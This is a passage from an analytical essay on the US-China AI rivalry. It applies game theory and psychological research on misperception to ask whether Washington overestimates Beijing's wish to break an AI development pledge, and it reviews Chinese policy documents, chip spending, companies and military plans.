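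Jervis's book compared this "spiral" account with one in which concessions encourage an aggressive state, and he thought each fitted some cases. Much later, in *Psychology and Security*, he admitted that he had given different answers over the years on whether the search for security had driven the Cold War. He also wondered whether his sympathy for the Democrats had shaped his early views.

### Character and circumstances

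People tend to attribute others' actions to character and their own to circumstances. Overrating the role of character is called the fundamental attribution error, or correspondence bias. An American official might see US chip controls as a response to Chinese military plans, but see Chinese mineral controls as a sign of what China is like. When a rival breaks a pledge, this habit leads an observer to infer a high T without asking what the rival was afraid of.

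In *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) looked for this pattern with parallel survey experiments run in the United States and China in 2016. They used two military scenarios, set in the South China Sea and Hawaii. Respondents in both countries attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. Chinese respondents took a far more negative view of American intentions than Americans took of Chinese intentions.

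*Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph by the psychologist Abbe (2026), reviews research that would suggest the opposite. American newspapers explained murders mainly by the killer's personality, while Chinese newspapers gave more weight to the situation. When Americans heard someone argue a position for pay, they still assumed the speaker believed it. In another experiment, a "director" who couldn't see all the objects on a grid told participants to move some of them. American students failed to take full account of the director's view in 24% of trials, while Chinese students almost never did.

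Abbe concludes that Chinese observers may have a slight advantage in understanding others. But if attention to circumstances protected people from misreading a rival, the Chinese respondents should have been more charitable. General thinking style apparently matters less than what people already believe about the other country. The cultural differences may also be smaller than the best-known studies suggest. Abbe cites a comparison of Americans and Chinese on 12 cognitive tasks that found very few differences, and a version of the director experiment in which British and Taiwanese participants made similar errors.

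American attitudes have also changed since 2016. The share of Americans calling China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. By 2026 the share with a favourable view had recovered from 14% in 2023 to 27%, but 71% still viewed China unfavourably. Abbe thinks Americans might now respond more like the Chinese sample.

### Enemy images

After visiting the Soviet Union, the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner wrote in 1961 that the Soviet picture of the United States was "curiously similar" to the American picture of the Soviet Union. Each side thought the other aggressive and itself peaceful. Abbe sees the same pattern today, with American officials calling China the "pacing threat" and Chinese officials calling the United States the "strong enemy".

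Such an image can directly affect estimates of a rival's payoffs. Abbe describes a study by Daniel Ames and colleagues (2012) in which American adults said they wanted both countries to reduce military activity in the South China Sea, but thought Chinese citizens wanted China alone to escalate. This is the American half of Plous's perceptual dilemma. Participants who felt similar to Chinese people assumed Chinese people shared their preferences, while those who felt different relied on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and eager to dominate. Neither method requires information about what Chinese people want, so either could give the wrong answer.

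A related error would lower a government's estimate of R. American negotiators often assume that the other party's interests oppose theirs on every issue. In research Abbe cites, negotiators who assumed this asked fewer questions about the other party's interests and judged them less accurately, yet overestimated how well they understood the issues. If Beijing also wanted time to make its systems safe, an official who assumed this might never find out.

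National pride does not fully explain why a government would overrate its rival's wish to defect. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) analysed elite and public surveys and found that Americans and Chinese saw each country's character very differently, but that people who thought their own country exceptional did not necessarily think badly of the other.

Survey respondents have no money at stake, so behaviour when money is at stake is a useful check. In *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, Gries had 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students play a two-person game in which either player could strike first. The Chinese and Japanese students struck each other and Americans more often than they struck their compatriots. In a second experiment, 127 American adults first watched CNN interviews with experts on economic ties between the United States and China. Favourable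 descriptions of the ties reduced pre-emptive strikes against Chinese players, and negative descriptions increased them. Most strikes were defensive. These players resembled assurance types who trusted the other side too little, and watching a television interview changed how much they trusted it.

### Offers from the wrong person

A government that firmly believes its rival is hostile can see even concessions as confirmation. In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), Ole Holsti analysed the public statements of John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state for most of the 1950s. When Soviet conduct became less hostile, Dulles attributed this to Soviet weakness, and his overall opinion of the Soviet Union stayed the same. If Soviet concessions were a sign of weakness, they were a reason to keep up the pressure.

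Psychologists call a milder form of this "reactive devaluation", which means valuing an offer less because a rival made it. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a proposal for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When told it came from Reagan, 90% of respondents thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80% when told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% when told it came from Gorbachev.

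Some discounting makes sense, since a rival rarely proposes what would hurt it and may know something about the terms that the other side doesn't. It becomes a mistake when the observer discounts so heavily that no offer could count as evidence. Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is a defecting type at 40%, and Beijing then offers to open its largest data centres to inspectors. If an assurance type would make this offer with probability 0.9 and a defecting type with probability 0.3, Washington's suspicion should fall to

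(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 18%

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a chance of about 18% that Beijing is a defecting type is low enough for Washington to keep the pledge. An official who thinks a defecting type would make the offer just as readily, as a trick, raises the probability of its doing so from 0.3 to 0.9. His estimate that Beijing is a defecting type then stays at 40%, which is too high. He would be right if the inspections were easy to evade, so the dispute should be about the inspections. Officials who reject an offer because of who made it never consider them.

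### Trying to see the rival's point of view

Imagining the situation as the rival sees it, the obvious remedy for officials, had opposite effects on American and Chinese respondents in an experiment by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek. They asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions before choosing a policy. This increased support among Americans for answering de-escalation in kind, but increased support among Chinese respondents for answering it with escalation. The Chinese respondents tended to see an American step back as a sign of weakness, and thinking about the American point of view strengthened that reading.

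The result makes sense if the exercise draws on beliefs that people already hold. Someone who thinks the rival is frightened will imagine its fear, and someone who thinks it is predatory will imagine its plans. Similarly, in an experiment that Abbe describes, taking a partner's perspective led students in China's Zhejiang province to send the partner more money in a cooperative setting and less in a competitive one.

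Trying to understand how other people see a threat doesn't ensure accuracy, even between citizens of one country. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, ran an experiment with 839 people in the United States. Half rated the danger they saw from climate change or illegal immigration on nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The other half guessed the ratings of people who worried about the issue. She compared the guesses with 500 sets of random answers.

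Participants who also thought the issue dangerous guessed better than chance. Those who didn't think it dangerous gave plausible answers less often than chance, though their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. They seem to have tried, but had the wrong idea of what a worried person is like. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions made no significant difference.

Although the study didn't examine AI or foreign rivals, it suggests that an American official who doesn't take loss of control seriously may be poor at judging whether Chinese leaders do, and why, however hard he tries. He would then probably misjudge P, and therefore T.

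Other attempts have had mixed results. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans about ratifying a treaty on climate change or nuclear weapons, first having some of them consider the view of China's or India's leader. According to Landau-Wells, this encouraged cooperation only among people with particular partisan leanings. In *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?* (2025), Mark Bell and Kai Quek tried reminders instead. In parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023, they prompted respondents to think about economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or how each side's fear increases the other's. None of the prompts readily reduced the sense of threat.

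The last prompt amounts to a short lesson in the security dilemma. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) says that any basic course in international relations should cover the concept. Bell and Quek's result gives reason to doubt that more such courses would help much.

More sustained exercises may work better. In a simulated arms race that Abbe cites, pairs of Canadian participants negotiated face to face over several rounds. Peaceful outcomes were more common when both participants took the other's perspective, but less common in pairs with more empathy, meaning that they shared the other's feelings. Abbe recommends "perspective seeking", or looking for information that could contradict one's picture of the rival. Until 2020, the US Army ran a course at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to compare how each side saw itself and the other.

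### How strength can increase fear

The political scientist Caleb Pomeroy argues in *The Damocles Delusion* (2025) that power makes a country less trusting of its rivals, even though it also gives the country less to fear from them. In his account, people who feel powerful pay less attention to others and rely more on instinct and prior belief, which makes a rival look more threatening.

He tested this on 880 adults in Beijing in July 2021. Respondents imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months and a 10% chance of eventually using it against them. Some led a much stronger country with a 90% chance of stopping the programme by force, while others led a country of similar strength with a 10% chance of stopping it. Although the danger was the same, those leading the stronger country rated the threat 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale. The effect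 was larger among respondents who already believed that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

In May 2024 he ran a longer version with 1,434 US adults, who read that the neighbour's motives were unclear. The table compares respondents who led a much stronger country with those who led a much weaker one.

| Response | Scale | Effect of leading the stronger country |
|---|---|---|
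| The neighbour probably has aggressive intentions | 7 points | +0.24 |
| Other countries nearby will soon seek nuclear weapons | 7 points | +0.15 |
| Confidence in one's own threat assessment | 10 points | +0.45 |
| Support for attacking the neighbour's nuclear sites | 10 points | +1.21 |

The largest effect is the least surprising. The stronger country's attack had a 90% chance of success and the weaker one's had 5%, so anyone weighing costs and benefits would be keener to attack from the stronger side. The effect on perceived intentions is better evidence of bias, since the neighbour's motives don't depend on how strong the respondent's country is, but the effect is small. An earlier experiment by David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero found the opposite, with people on the stronger side perceiving less military threat.

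Pomeroy found the same association outside these experiments. Among 245 members of the Russian elite interviewed in 2020, those who thought Russian power was growing were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. In 300 volumes of American diplomatic records from the Cold War, he found that words for American strength were more closely associated with words for Soviet, Chinese and Vietnamese threats than words for American weakness were. These are correlations, and officials who see a threat have good reason to discuss their own strength.

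If Pomeroy is right, an American lead in AI chips could make Washington more suspicious of Beijing. He thinks the situation would be most worrying if each country believed it had the advantage. The effects he measured are too small to cause a race by themselves, but they might matter to a government whose doubt was already close to its limit.

### Whether officials do better

Most participants in these experiments were students or other members of the public, and none of the experiments asked about an AI pledge. Senior officials know more and face consequences if they are wrong. But Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that political scientists had overstated the differences in how the two groups make decisions.

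Expertise doesn't always bring accuracy either. In seven paired surveys between 2004 and 2024, Kertzer and colleagues found that American foreign policy elites consistently thought the American public more isolationist than it was. They were misjudging fellow citizens, whose opinions they could look up in polls. They have much less evidence when they judge the Chinese leadership.

Committees do not reliably correct their members' biases either. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), by Kertzer and colleagues, reports three large experiments in which groups were as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation and to reading hostile intent into others' acts. Neither a leader nor a diverse membership made a significant difference. In a later experiment, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised it less in response to new information.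 Groups may also be slow to revise their beliefs about a rival's wish to defect, though that is different from resolve.

### What agencies and firms gain from alarm

Military staffs prepare for the worst a rival could do, because they may lose a war if they underestimate the rival but only waste money if they overestimate it. This is a sensible way to decide how many ships to build, but a poor way to judge whether the rival would keep a pledge. The trust threshold already includes the harm of being cheated, as P − S, so an official who also raises his estimate of the rival's hostility to be safe counts that harm twice.

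Small adjustments of this kind can add up. Suppose an American analyst puts the chance that Beijing is a defecting type at 20%, or odds of one to four. His supervisor raises the odds by half as a precaution, and her superior does the same, so the president reads 36%. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the president should keep the pledge at 20% and break it at 36%, although nobody has learned anything new about Beijing.

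Agencies may also benefit from a particular estimate. In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 50 and 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, argued for a higher number. By September, satellite photographs had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25. Yet the strategist Albert Wohlstetter later showed that American forecasts for much of the 1960s had been too low, so we can't tell from an agency's interest in alarm which way its estimates are wrong. Photographs could also correct these errors because they concerned capability, but a rival's T can't be photographed.

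Secrecy makes errors about payoffs harder to correct. An American analyst can see a new data centre in satellite images, but may see no sign that a Chinese laboratory has decided not to train a dangerous model. China launched missiles in response to a visit to Taiwan in August 2022 by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. According to Abbe, American leaders noted afterwards that each side tended to read too much into the other's actions and too little into its restraint. Jervis observed that governments also tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. Outsiders who can't see the arguments inside a secretive government, or between it and its AI companies, are especially likely to make that mistake.

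The best evidence on career incentives comes from Washington. For *Under Pressure*, a draft paper, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. They found diverse views, contrary to the common complaint of a rigid consensus, but many participants described groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. If advisers privately hold moderate views but express harsher ones, they could give a president an exaggerated account of Beijing's aims that they don't believe themselves. Advisers' influence on presidents is fairly well established. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and found that the more hawks dominated the debate, the more likely presidents were to choose conflict,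 even allowing for the president's own views.

Comparable evidence from Beijing is scarce. On the *security dilemma* page of the blog Duck of Minerva, a former Pentagon official writes that, in his opinion, the security bureaucracies of both countries encourage mistrust and pessimistic assumptions. In another version of the essay, *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy figures, he also doubts whether either country's intentions are still defensive. The threat may therefore be real even if the bureaucracies have an incentive to exaggerate it.

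AI companies have interests too, but not all of them gain from alarm about China. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America would effectively lose the AI race if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American ones could not use copyrighted material. The warning supported a legal change that would have benefited OpenAI. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and has argued against export controls, so it has more to gain from a reassuring view of the rivalry. Officials have reason to discount what each company says about China, but a company's interest in a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

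The same is true of the psychological evidence. Suppose a president's advisers put the chance that Beijing is a defecting type at 60%, and he believes their habits of mind have doubled the odds. Halving the odds gives 43%, which is still above one third, so he should still break the pledge. If they had said 45%, the same correction would give 29%, and he should keep the pledge. No experiment has established how large the correction should be for a real government. He would need evidence about Beijing to find out whether his advisers have exaggerated at all.

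## How does Washington read Beijing's AI aims, and is it right?

American analysts mostly agree that Beijing wants China to lead the world in AI, but disagree about what kind of AI it has in mind. Some think China is trying to build AGI or superintelligence first and would use any American restraint to pull ahead. Others think Beijing mainly wants factories, hospitals and police forces to use AI, and has given superintelligence little thought. If the first group is right, Beijing would probably break a pledge to limit AI development. The second view leaves more room for an agreement, though less than it may seem.

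### A rival that would exploit restraint

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI, and all 12 commissioners voted for it. The report said that China was trying to displace the United States as the leading global power, and accused China of "blatant disregard for global norms and international agreements". Its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), argued that whichever country led in technologies with first-mover advantages would tip the balance of power. The commissioners didn't use game theory, but a government like the one they describe would value a one-sided lead (T) above mutual restraint (R), and would sign a pledge intending to break it.

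The chapter has plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but hardly any about AGI. The 793-page report mentions AGI only when recommending that America race to build it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who later joined Trump's State Department, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report contains no evidence for this.

Some of the Commission's evidence also suggests a different motive. The chapter traces China's drive for technological independence to a fear, dating back to Mao's time, of domination by more advanced foreign powers. This fear is evidence of a low S, because a government that has it would suffer badly if it held back while its rival didn't. Such a government could still be an assurance type, but it would need a lot of confidence in Washington before it complied.

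Commissioner Michael Kuiken explained his reasoning in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), saying that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time and shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This advice is about China's capability, and a country can surprise its rival without intending to cheat it. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. His answer leaves out the outcome a pledge would aim for, in which neither government builds AGI.

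China's record on an earlier pledge is more direct evidence. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would sponsor cyber-espionage for commercial gain. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, an essay from Trump's first term, mentions reports that China had resumed the practice. If the reports were right, Beijing broke a promise that was hard to verify and profitable to break. But relations had also deteriorated by then, so the breach wouldn't show whether Beijing had always meant to cheat or stopped complying once it expected less from Washington.

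Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a conclusion similar to the Commission's without claiming to know what Beijing wants. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, and might even let the country ahead destroy a rival's nuclear forces. He thought the Chinese Communist Party had not yet grasped this. Once it did, he expected it to outbuild the United States in electricity and computing power, and to steal the algorithms it lacked.

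Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". A government that believed in superintelligence enough to fear it would also believe that a lag of months could become permanent. Each side would therefore want to break out of an agreement and expect the other to do the same. For both governments, the payoff from breaking an agreement the other keeps (T) would exceed the payoff from both keeping it (R), so his prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on Chinese malice.

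The argument works only if the prize outweighs the danger, and a government that comes to believe in superintelligence will raise its estimates of both. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with a 15% risk of losing control, two equally capable countries are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma once they think disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously, and wants America to have a large enough lead that it could stop for perhaps six months to make its systems safe. But he doesn't consider that the same fear might restrain Beijing. He expects the frontrunner to be careful and the laggard to race, as in the world Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

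Trump's officials have been less united about what Beijing is racing towards. In their July 2025 action plan, they said whichever country came to dominate AI would gain overwhelming advantages, according to a summary of Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*. Yet Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissing imminent AGI as "a distraction". David Sacks, then the president's leading AI adviser, said America would win if the world ran on American technology instead of Chinese. On Sacks's view, China would gain mostly customers and influence from a lead, a much smaller T than the power to disarm an enemy.

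Some American critics also treat Chinese concern about safety as a trick. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". He was accusing China of encouraging American restraint in order to exploit it. A defecting type would have reason to do that, but an assurance type would also ask for restraint.

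### A rival with other priorities

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, gave the opposite reading in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably wouldn't be enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy could depend less on cheap exports.

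Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what AI could do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, describes Chinese developers competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. This strategy would make sense under a theory from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries gain power more by spreading technologies such as electricity through their economies than by inventing them first. Ding's theory is about what makes countries powerful, so it isn't evidence that Chinese leaders agree with him. But China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine in the party newspaper, People's Daily.

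If these writers are right, Beijing has a low T for superintelligence because it doesn't expect the first country to build it to win everything. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also say that China has a strong appetite for cooperation on AI risks, which is a claim about R. That claim needs separate evidence, since a government with little interest in building superintelligence first may still be unwilling to sign a pledge about it.

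The agreement among these specialists is also weaker evidence than it seems. They are well informed about China, but they partly rely on each other and on the same few documents. The Transformer article, for example, quotes both Sheehan and Chan and draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

A 2025 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, rejects the choice between the two readings. It argues that the party sees general intelligence as both attainable and necessary, and is combining frontier research and practical use in one state-directed project. If so, T would be high and R low, because a limit on advanced models would also hold back the economy.

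ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. It finds the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, but accepts the Believer's point that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 changed the discussion. Like the two characters, real analysts often rely on different Chinese sources. Those who see a race to AGI tend to quote company founders, while skeptics tend to quote government plans.

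### What the party has told its own officials

In July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which called for China to catch up in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a global leader by 2030. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had such ambitions in mind when she said, in a remark quoted by Brookings, that a country announcing it would do whatever it took to surpass the United States would get an American response.

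The plan is good evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI, but its measures of leadership are mostly economic. It set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It also calls for closer ties between civilian and military research. But the plan came out more than five years before ChatGPT, so we can't infer from it what Chinese leaders think about superintelligence now.

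The Politburo, which comprises the party's most senior officials, has mentioned general AI since then, calling in April 2023 for attention to its development and to preventing its risks. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is the usual translation of AGI but more literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who uses it might mean a machine that outperforms people at everything, or just a model that can do many jobs.

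At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance, a strong focus on applications, and a concentrated effort to master advanced chips and basic software. He also said that AI brought opportunities and unprecedented risks, and asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. His published remarks fit the second reading better than the first, though his call for self-reliance shows how little he trusts foreign suppliers.

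The AI Plus initiative turned this focus on applications into targets. In August 2025 the State Council asked for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Transformer points out that the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent priorities are economic growth and dealing with an ageing population.

China's five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country to exploring ways to develop general AI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on LessWrong, treats this as a declared aim but notes that it takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. A commenter thought the phrase was ambiguous and warned against relying on a machine translation. The wording is too weak to show a national race to AGI, but it is evidence against the claim that Beijing has no interest in it.

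These texts deserve more weight than speeches to foreigners, because Chinese ministries and provinces use them to decide what to fund. If the party wanted the whole country to race to superintelligence, it would eventually have to tell the people doing the work. But a small secret programme would not appear in these texts, just as the Soviet biological weapons programme did not appear in Moscow's public plans. Even a Politburo readout contains only what the party chose to publish, and outsiders have almost no access to the discussion behind it. Public material is also getting harder to find. In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the U.S.-China Commission asked Congress to fund a permanent archive of Chinese web pages because they were disappearing more and more often.

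### Chips and computing power

China's spending on chips is the costliest evidence of its ambitions. The Commission cites an estimate that the state put more than $150 billion into semiconductors between 2014 and early 2024, before a national fund raised another $47.5 billion. *China's next five-year bet*, from the German research institute MERICS, cites a Bloomberg report of plans for up to €60 billion more. The city of Beijing subsidises companies that buy domestically controlled AI chips and aims to make its computing infrastructure fully self-reliant by 2027.

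Beijing would need to spend like this to dominate AI, but also to survive American export controls. In 2023 the State Council justified the drive for self-reliance as a response to foreign "containment". China also makes phones, cars and weapons that need chips, and it began subsidising the chip industry long before large language models existed. The spending is large enough to prove that Beijing cares about chips, but it is weak evidence of whether Beijing wants to get ahead or to avoid being cut off.

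How China uses its computing power could be more informative. Transformer notes that the government has made no concerted move to centralise it, as a serious state effort to build AGI in the American way would require. Chan's newsletter, High Capacity, likewise describes an industrial policy that relies partly on "state-backed AI labs" formed by local governments, and finds that China lags far behind the United States in computing capacity. Chan told AI Proem that Americans often mistake a mixture of state support and private experiment for top-down command.

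But China may have dispersed its computing power because it had too little to do anything else. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If shortages explain the strategy, the strategy reflects China's capabilities more than its payoffs, and Beijing might behave differently once it had the chips.

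A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is a defecting type at 40%, and thinks that an assurance type would leave its computing power dispersed 95% of the time. If a defecting type would do so only 60% of the time, because of shortages or secrecy, the absence of a central programme should lower Washington's suspicion to

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 30%

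If shortages are so severe that a defecting type would do so 90% of the time, suspicion falls only to 39%. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, Washington should keep the pledge only if its suspicion is no higher than one third, so it should keep the pledge in the first case and break it in the second. Two analysts could therefore disagree about the pledge even if they agreed on every fact about Chinese data centres.

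The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has given more attention to the other route. *Two Loops* (2026), by the Commission's researchers, argues that China can use open AI models to collect valuable data from its factories, even without the best chips. Even successful limits on the computing power used for training might therefore fail to stop China from gaining an advantage. The paper still warns of Chinese dominance, but of a kind that doesn't require Beijing to reach AGI first.

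### What Chinese companies want

Chinese companies talk about superintelligence much more openly than the party does. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), said that AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. In his account, AI would first learn from people, then act for them, and finally improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. The Jamestown analysis treats Wu's statement as a sign of what the party-state believes.

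That inference is doubtful. Alibaba sells computing power, so it gains when customers think AI will need a lot of it. Party leaders have disciplined Alibaba before, and Wu doesn't speak for them. Americans would object if a Chinese analyst quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as proof of what the White House wanted. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded the claim was a sales pitch.

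However, Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as another executive who, like Wu, talks about AGI as a turning point. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese laboratories' interest in getting AI to do the research that produces better AI, which many American researchers expect to decide the race. It reports that, by current assessments, China isn't close to achieving this. Chinese AI companies also have less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

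Money and computing power may be poor measures of Beijing's aims if Chinese researchers expect to reach AGI by another path. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough to reach AGI and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown's CSET, describes projects in Wuhan that expose AI to real-world problems and argues that they support China's progress towards general AI. An American analyst who looked only for a giant data centre would miss such a programme. The programme would probably also be slower and more visible than the secret sprint that Aschenbrenner fears, since it involves putting robots and sensors in a city.

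The party could take over a company's work if it decided that superintelligence mattered. Washington therefore has reason to watch Chinese laboratories closely, because their progress determines what Beijing could do soon after changing its mind. That progress is weaker evidence of what Beijing wants now.

### What the armed forces want

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has a clearer interest in getting ahead. Its strategists write about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps direct weapons, process information and speed up commanders' decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper said such warfare was on the horizon, and at a party congress in 2022 Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. The Commission says China is also pursuing AI for "cognitive warfare", or efforts to influence what an enemy thinks.

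This is strong evidence of a high T for military AI. If the PLA had drones and faster targeting while American forces did without them, it would have a real advantage in a conflict over Taiwan, even without AGI. Beijing may therefore be a defecting type on a pledge about drones, whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

Some Chinese military writers have doubts about AI, though. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders couldn't trust. Some of this caution is about losing a battle because a system fails, which gives the PLA a reason to test its weapons but not necessarily to accept limits on them. It is also weak evidence of concern about an AI escaping human control altogether.

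Xi's statements on human control don't necessarily conflict with the PLA's plans. He could sincerely want people to decide on nuclear launches, as he and Biden affirmed in Lima, and also want AI to choose targets for drones.

### Do Chinese leaders fear losing control?

Beijing's published statements acknowledge AI risk, contrary to what an American official might assume. But much of the warmest language is in texts for foreigners. In an English-language piece, CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says China has repeatedly shown that it is open to international dialogue on AI safety. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and its action plan of July 2025 also call for safe and controllable AI. A government that intended to defect would lose almost nothing by publishing all of this.

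China has also worked to build an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It had 29 founding signatories by the 2026 World AI Conference, where Xi gave the keynote speech, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Building the organization took more effort than giving a speech, but it also gives China influence over global rules, which Beijing would want even if it cared nothing about loss of control. The same publication discusses reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting its most advanced models. Such limits would suggest that the government had begun to see those models as strategic assets, and perhaps that its T was rising.

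Evidence from inside China is more useful. In remarks to the Politburo in 2025, Xi asked officials to prepare for AI emergencies. A party resolution on reform in July 2024 had called for an AI "security oversight system", in the translation used by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. Sheehan called it the clearest indication yet that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the phrase covers both chatbots that criticise the party and systems that escape control.

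China's binding rules have mostly dealt with the first kind of danger. Regulations from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to ensure that its output upholds "core socialist values". Loss of control appears more clearly in voluntary guidance. Preventing it is one of the principles in the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams, though they could not be fined for breaking them.

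The party's concern with political control gives it its own reason to fear an AI that doesn't obey. Aschenbrenner considered that Beijing might see AI as a threat to its rule and regulate it heavily, but wrote that he "wouldn't count on it". The same concern could also make the party want superintelligence, since he thinks a dictator with a loyal one could never be overthrown. Whether the party fears or wants superintelligence therefore depends on how sure it is that it could keep the system loyal.

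Research published in 2026 hasn't settled what China's leaders believe about AGI. In February, Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (High Capacity, 2026) found that Chinese researchers and technology executives talk openly about AGI, but that policymakers don't seem focused on racing to reach it. Transformer's sources said much the same three months later. Chan and these sources were all interpreting public texts and behaviour, and none reported what a Politburo member had said in private.

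Their evidence may also soon be out of date. The party had agreed the outline of the new five-year plan by October 2025, so it can't reflect what happened in AI in 2026. Aschenbrenner predicted that Beijing's views would change once AI began to automate software engineering and earn huge revenues. When Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, he may have been repeating an old formula or reacting to the incidents of 2026. We can't tell which from the published summaries.

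### What this implies about T, R and P

The public record to mid-2026 gives little reason to think that China's leaders believed reaching superintelligence first would bring a decisive advantage. Americans who assumed they did probably overestimated China's T. The evidence for a high T is much stronger for military AI and chips.

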